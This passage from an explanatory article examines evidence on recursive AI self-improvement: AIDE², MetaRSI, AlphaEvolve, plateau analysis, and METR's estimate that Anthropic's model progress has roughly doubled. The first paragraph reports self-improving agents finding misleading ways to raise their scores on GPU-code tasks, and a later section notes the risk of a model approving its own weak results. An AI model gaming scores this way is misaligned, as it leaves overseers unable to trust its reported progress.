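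The gains carried over to four sets of tasks that had not been used to choose the rewrites, and the final agent matched or beat the company's agent on all of them. Three of the sets resembled the tasks used during the run, while the fourth, weather forecasting, was a new kind of problem. But an earlier version, from step 47, beat the final one on two of the four sets. On tasks that required faster code for graphics processors, the final agent found misleading ways to raise its score 32 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the original agent.

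The outer agent stayed the same throughout the main run, so these results don't show that AIDE² got better at improving itself. To test that, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test, in which they put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the company's agent, starting both from the same point. After three runs of 50 proposals each, the average grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The self-improved agent got close to its final grade in about half as many steps, but the runs varied so much that they called the result inconclusive.

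*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaRSI, a system that can change its training data, its weights, the code around the model, and the rules for deciding which of these to change next. *What Improves, Who Drives It* reports a direct comparison from the same starting point, in which the system gained 7.2 points in the second stage if it had revised its improvement procedure and 4.9 if it hadn't. Over five stages the totals were 26.2 and 20.7, not counting the resources used for the revision. Revising the procedure brought larger gains, but the gains still shrank from stage to stage in both cases.

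### AlphaEvolve and the need for an automatic test

AlphaEvolve improves other programs, some of which Google uses to build and run its AI. An engineer marks the parts of a program that may change and writes an automatic test. Google's Gemini models then propose edits, and the programs that score best become the starting points for further edits. The models' weights and the test stay fixed during a run.

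Google DeepMind reported several practical results in May 2025. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity. A second change removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming tensor processor. A third made one of the calculations used to train Gemini 23 per cent faster, which shortened the training run by 1 per cent.

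The last result is a small example of Good's loop, since Gemini helped to speed up the training of Gemini. If every generation shortened the next one's training by 1 per cent, halving the training time would take 69 generations. Gains of that size are useful to a company with large electricity bills, but an explosion in the growth model would require much larger ones. Engineers also still had to choose the problem and write the test.

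Most self-improving systems depend on such tests. In a survey of 45 systems, Tan and colleagues found that 69 per cent measured their progress by something a computer can check, such as a numerical target or an answer key. They also looked for improvement loops in 22 fields and found 55. All but two were in fields where results are usually checked by a test, a simulation or the reproduction of a known result. The other two were a loop in robotics and a narrow one in law. Eight fields had none.

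In AI research, a computer can easily measure whether a change makes training faster, but whether a new line of research is worth two years of effort may remain unclear until the two years are over. A system could therefore make rapid progress on work that is easy to measure while people still make most of the decisions about work that takes a long time to judge.

### When a plateau belongs to the test

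A system may still be improving when its score levels off. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, prove that if every round raises a score with a fixed maximum, the gains must eventually shrink towards zero. An agent that starts at 20 per cent has only 80 points left to gain, so it can't gain a full point in each of 81 rounds. This would be true even if the machine's abilities were growing explosively. If its score rises from 98 to 99 and then to 99.5 per cent, the second gain is half the first, even though each round halves the number of mistakes.

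The maximum score can't explain most of the plateaus in these experiments. The Darwin Gödel Machine finished at 50 per cent. R-Quest levelled off at an average of 52 per cent. Its best model in the first five rounds scored 93 per cent on school mathematics but only 13 and 14 per cent on two sets of competition problems. R-Quest was more likely limited by its small model or by the questions it could write for itself. The maximum also can't explain why R-Zero fell below its starting score.

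Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also argue that an agent's performance must level off unless the set of changes it can reach keeps growing. New tools might enlarge that set without any change to the model. For example, an agent might write a script that tests one part of a program in isolation, then use it to check repairs that it couldn't check before. The researchers assume that a model with frozen weights still has a ceiling, however good its tools become.

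Their own measurements show how hard it is to find the cause of a plateau. They gave coding agents four rounds to fix each of 55 real software problems. With Claude Sonnet, the average gain per round after the first attempt fell from 15.6 points to 6.8 and then 2.9. The agent stopped working on a problem once it had solved it, so the later averages included more zeros, and the unsolved problems were the hardest. The gains could have fallen even if the agent worked just as well in every round.

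They also examined 401 sessions in which programmers worked with AI. In 70 per cent of the sessions with more than one saved change, the amount of code changed declined as the session went on. The same pattern appeared in 9,395 sessions from before AI coding tools existed. Those programmers were presumably tidying up towards the end of a job, so the decline doesn't show that they had reached the limit of human ability.

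Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose a better experiment, which they haven't run. It would keep the model fixed, add tools one at a time, and use the same problems in every round. If each new tool let the agent solve problems it couldn't solve before in any number of attempts, the earlier plateau would have been a limit of the tools.

A rising score can be misleading too. *What Improves, Who Drives It* points out that a stronger successor isn't necessarily a better improver. To test this, researchers should give the old and new improvers the same starting system and budget, along with fresh tasks, and count the resources used to build the new improver. The ignition test for AIDE² came fairly close to this standard and was inconclusive. The comparison for MetaRSI was positive, but its shrinking gains don't suggest an explosion.

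### Anthropic's faster progress

An AI company is also a self-improving system in a loose sense, because its staff use each model to help build the next. It can change everything, including the weights, data, code and research methods. The evaluation organisation METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

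METR's team spent eleven weeks examining test results, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the current acceleration, about 80 per cent of which it tentatively attributed to AI. If progress is now twice as fast and that share is right, then without AI Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

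The main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to such tests than competitors' models.

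Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The headline estimate therefore depends partly on the judgement of a few people who saw data they can't publish.

The published figures had already caused some disagreement. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the same report. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have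 crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Asking employees how much AI helps them is a poor substitute for measuring progress. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing its sample size, its coarse questions and the difficulty people have in judging their own productivity. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their own productivity.

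METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and progress on other work may have sped up less. Epoch AI found that the acceleration in its measures was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have focused their training.

### Longer tasks and weak judgement

Measurements made outside the AI companies also show rapid progress on work with clear answers. On METR's original time horizon chart, the length of task that leading models can complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

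*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every alternative tried. The time horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human completion times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. Forecasters can therefore rely more on the trend than on any one model's exact time horizon.

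Models do much worse when the work requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Tan and colleagues found a related gap between knowing a subject and practising it. They compared six pairs of tests, and in every pair AI scored 35 to 83 points lower on a field's practical work than on questions about the field. The comparison is rough because the same system took both tests in only one of the six pairs.

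An automated researcher may not need original ideas to make progress. The search policy in the final version of AIDE² includes a rule, published in 2002, for balancing new options against proven ones. A machine that applied every known method in the right place could make considerable progress, but it would eventually run out of known methods to apply and would then need ideas as original as the transformer.

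If models judge research poorly, a company that lets them decide which research to continue could have a serious problem. R-Zero went wrong because its solver was graded against its own answers, and a company could make the same mistake on a larger scale if a model approved its own weak results and then trained its successor on them.

### Separating AI from people, compute and money

Even a measured acceleration in AI progress doesn't show how much AI itself contributed, because AI companies are hiring more researchers, buying more chips and spending more on data while their staff use better models. These changes also affect one another. AI agents need chips to run their experiments, more chips make the next model better, and better models attract the investment that pays for more people and chips.

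Suppose a company doubles its research computing and gives its staff AI agents, and progress becomes three times as fast. The extra computing alone might have raised the pace by 40 per cent, and the agents alone by 30 per cent, because they would often have been waiting for chips. Most of the gain comes from having both, so the share credited to AI depends on which change is counted first. The comparison of old and new SAT solvers had the same problem, although in that case the researchers could run all four combinations.

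Steady progress wouldn't show that AI contributes nothing, either. If research gets harder over time, AI could be doing a growing share of the work and keeping the pace from slowing.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its main products in May 2026. But Brooks's formula applies here, since researchers also spend time choosing experiments, waiting for them to finish and interpreting the results. The code might also include many small programs that nobody would have bothered to write before.

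A company could get a better answer by randomly assigning some teams to work without AI for several months and comparing their progress with that of similar teams that use it. The trial would put the company at a disadvantage against its competitors. It would also probably understate AI's effect, since the teams without AI would still use tools and training data that AI had helped their colleagues make.

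A single doubling of speed also can't show whether the loop is accelerating. Anthropic might have gained a one-off boost when its staff adopted coding agents, after which progress would continue at the new pace. In an intelligence explosion, each generation of models would raise the pace again. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, so annual measurements may soon help to distinguish a one-off boost from an explosion. A second doubling would be particularly strong evidence of an explosion if it came without a matching increase in staff and chips.
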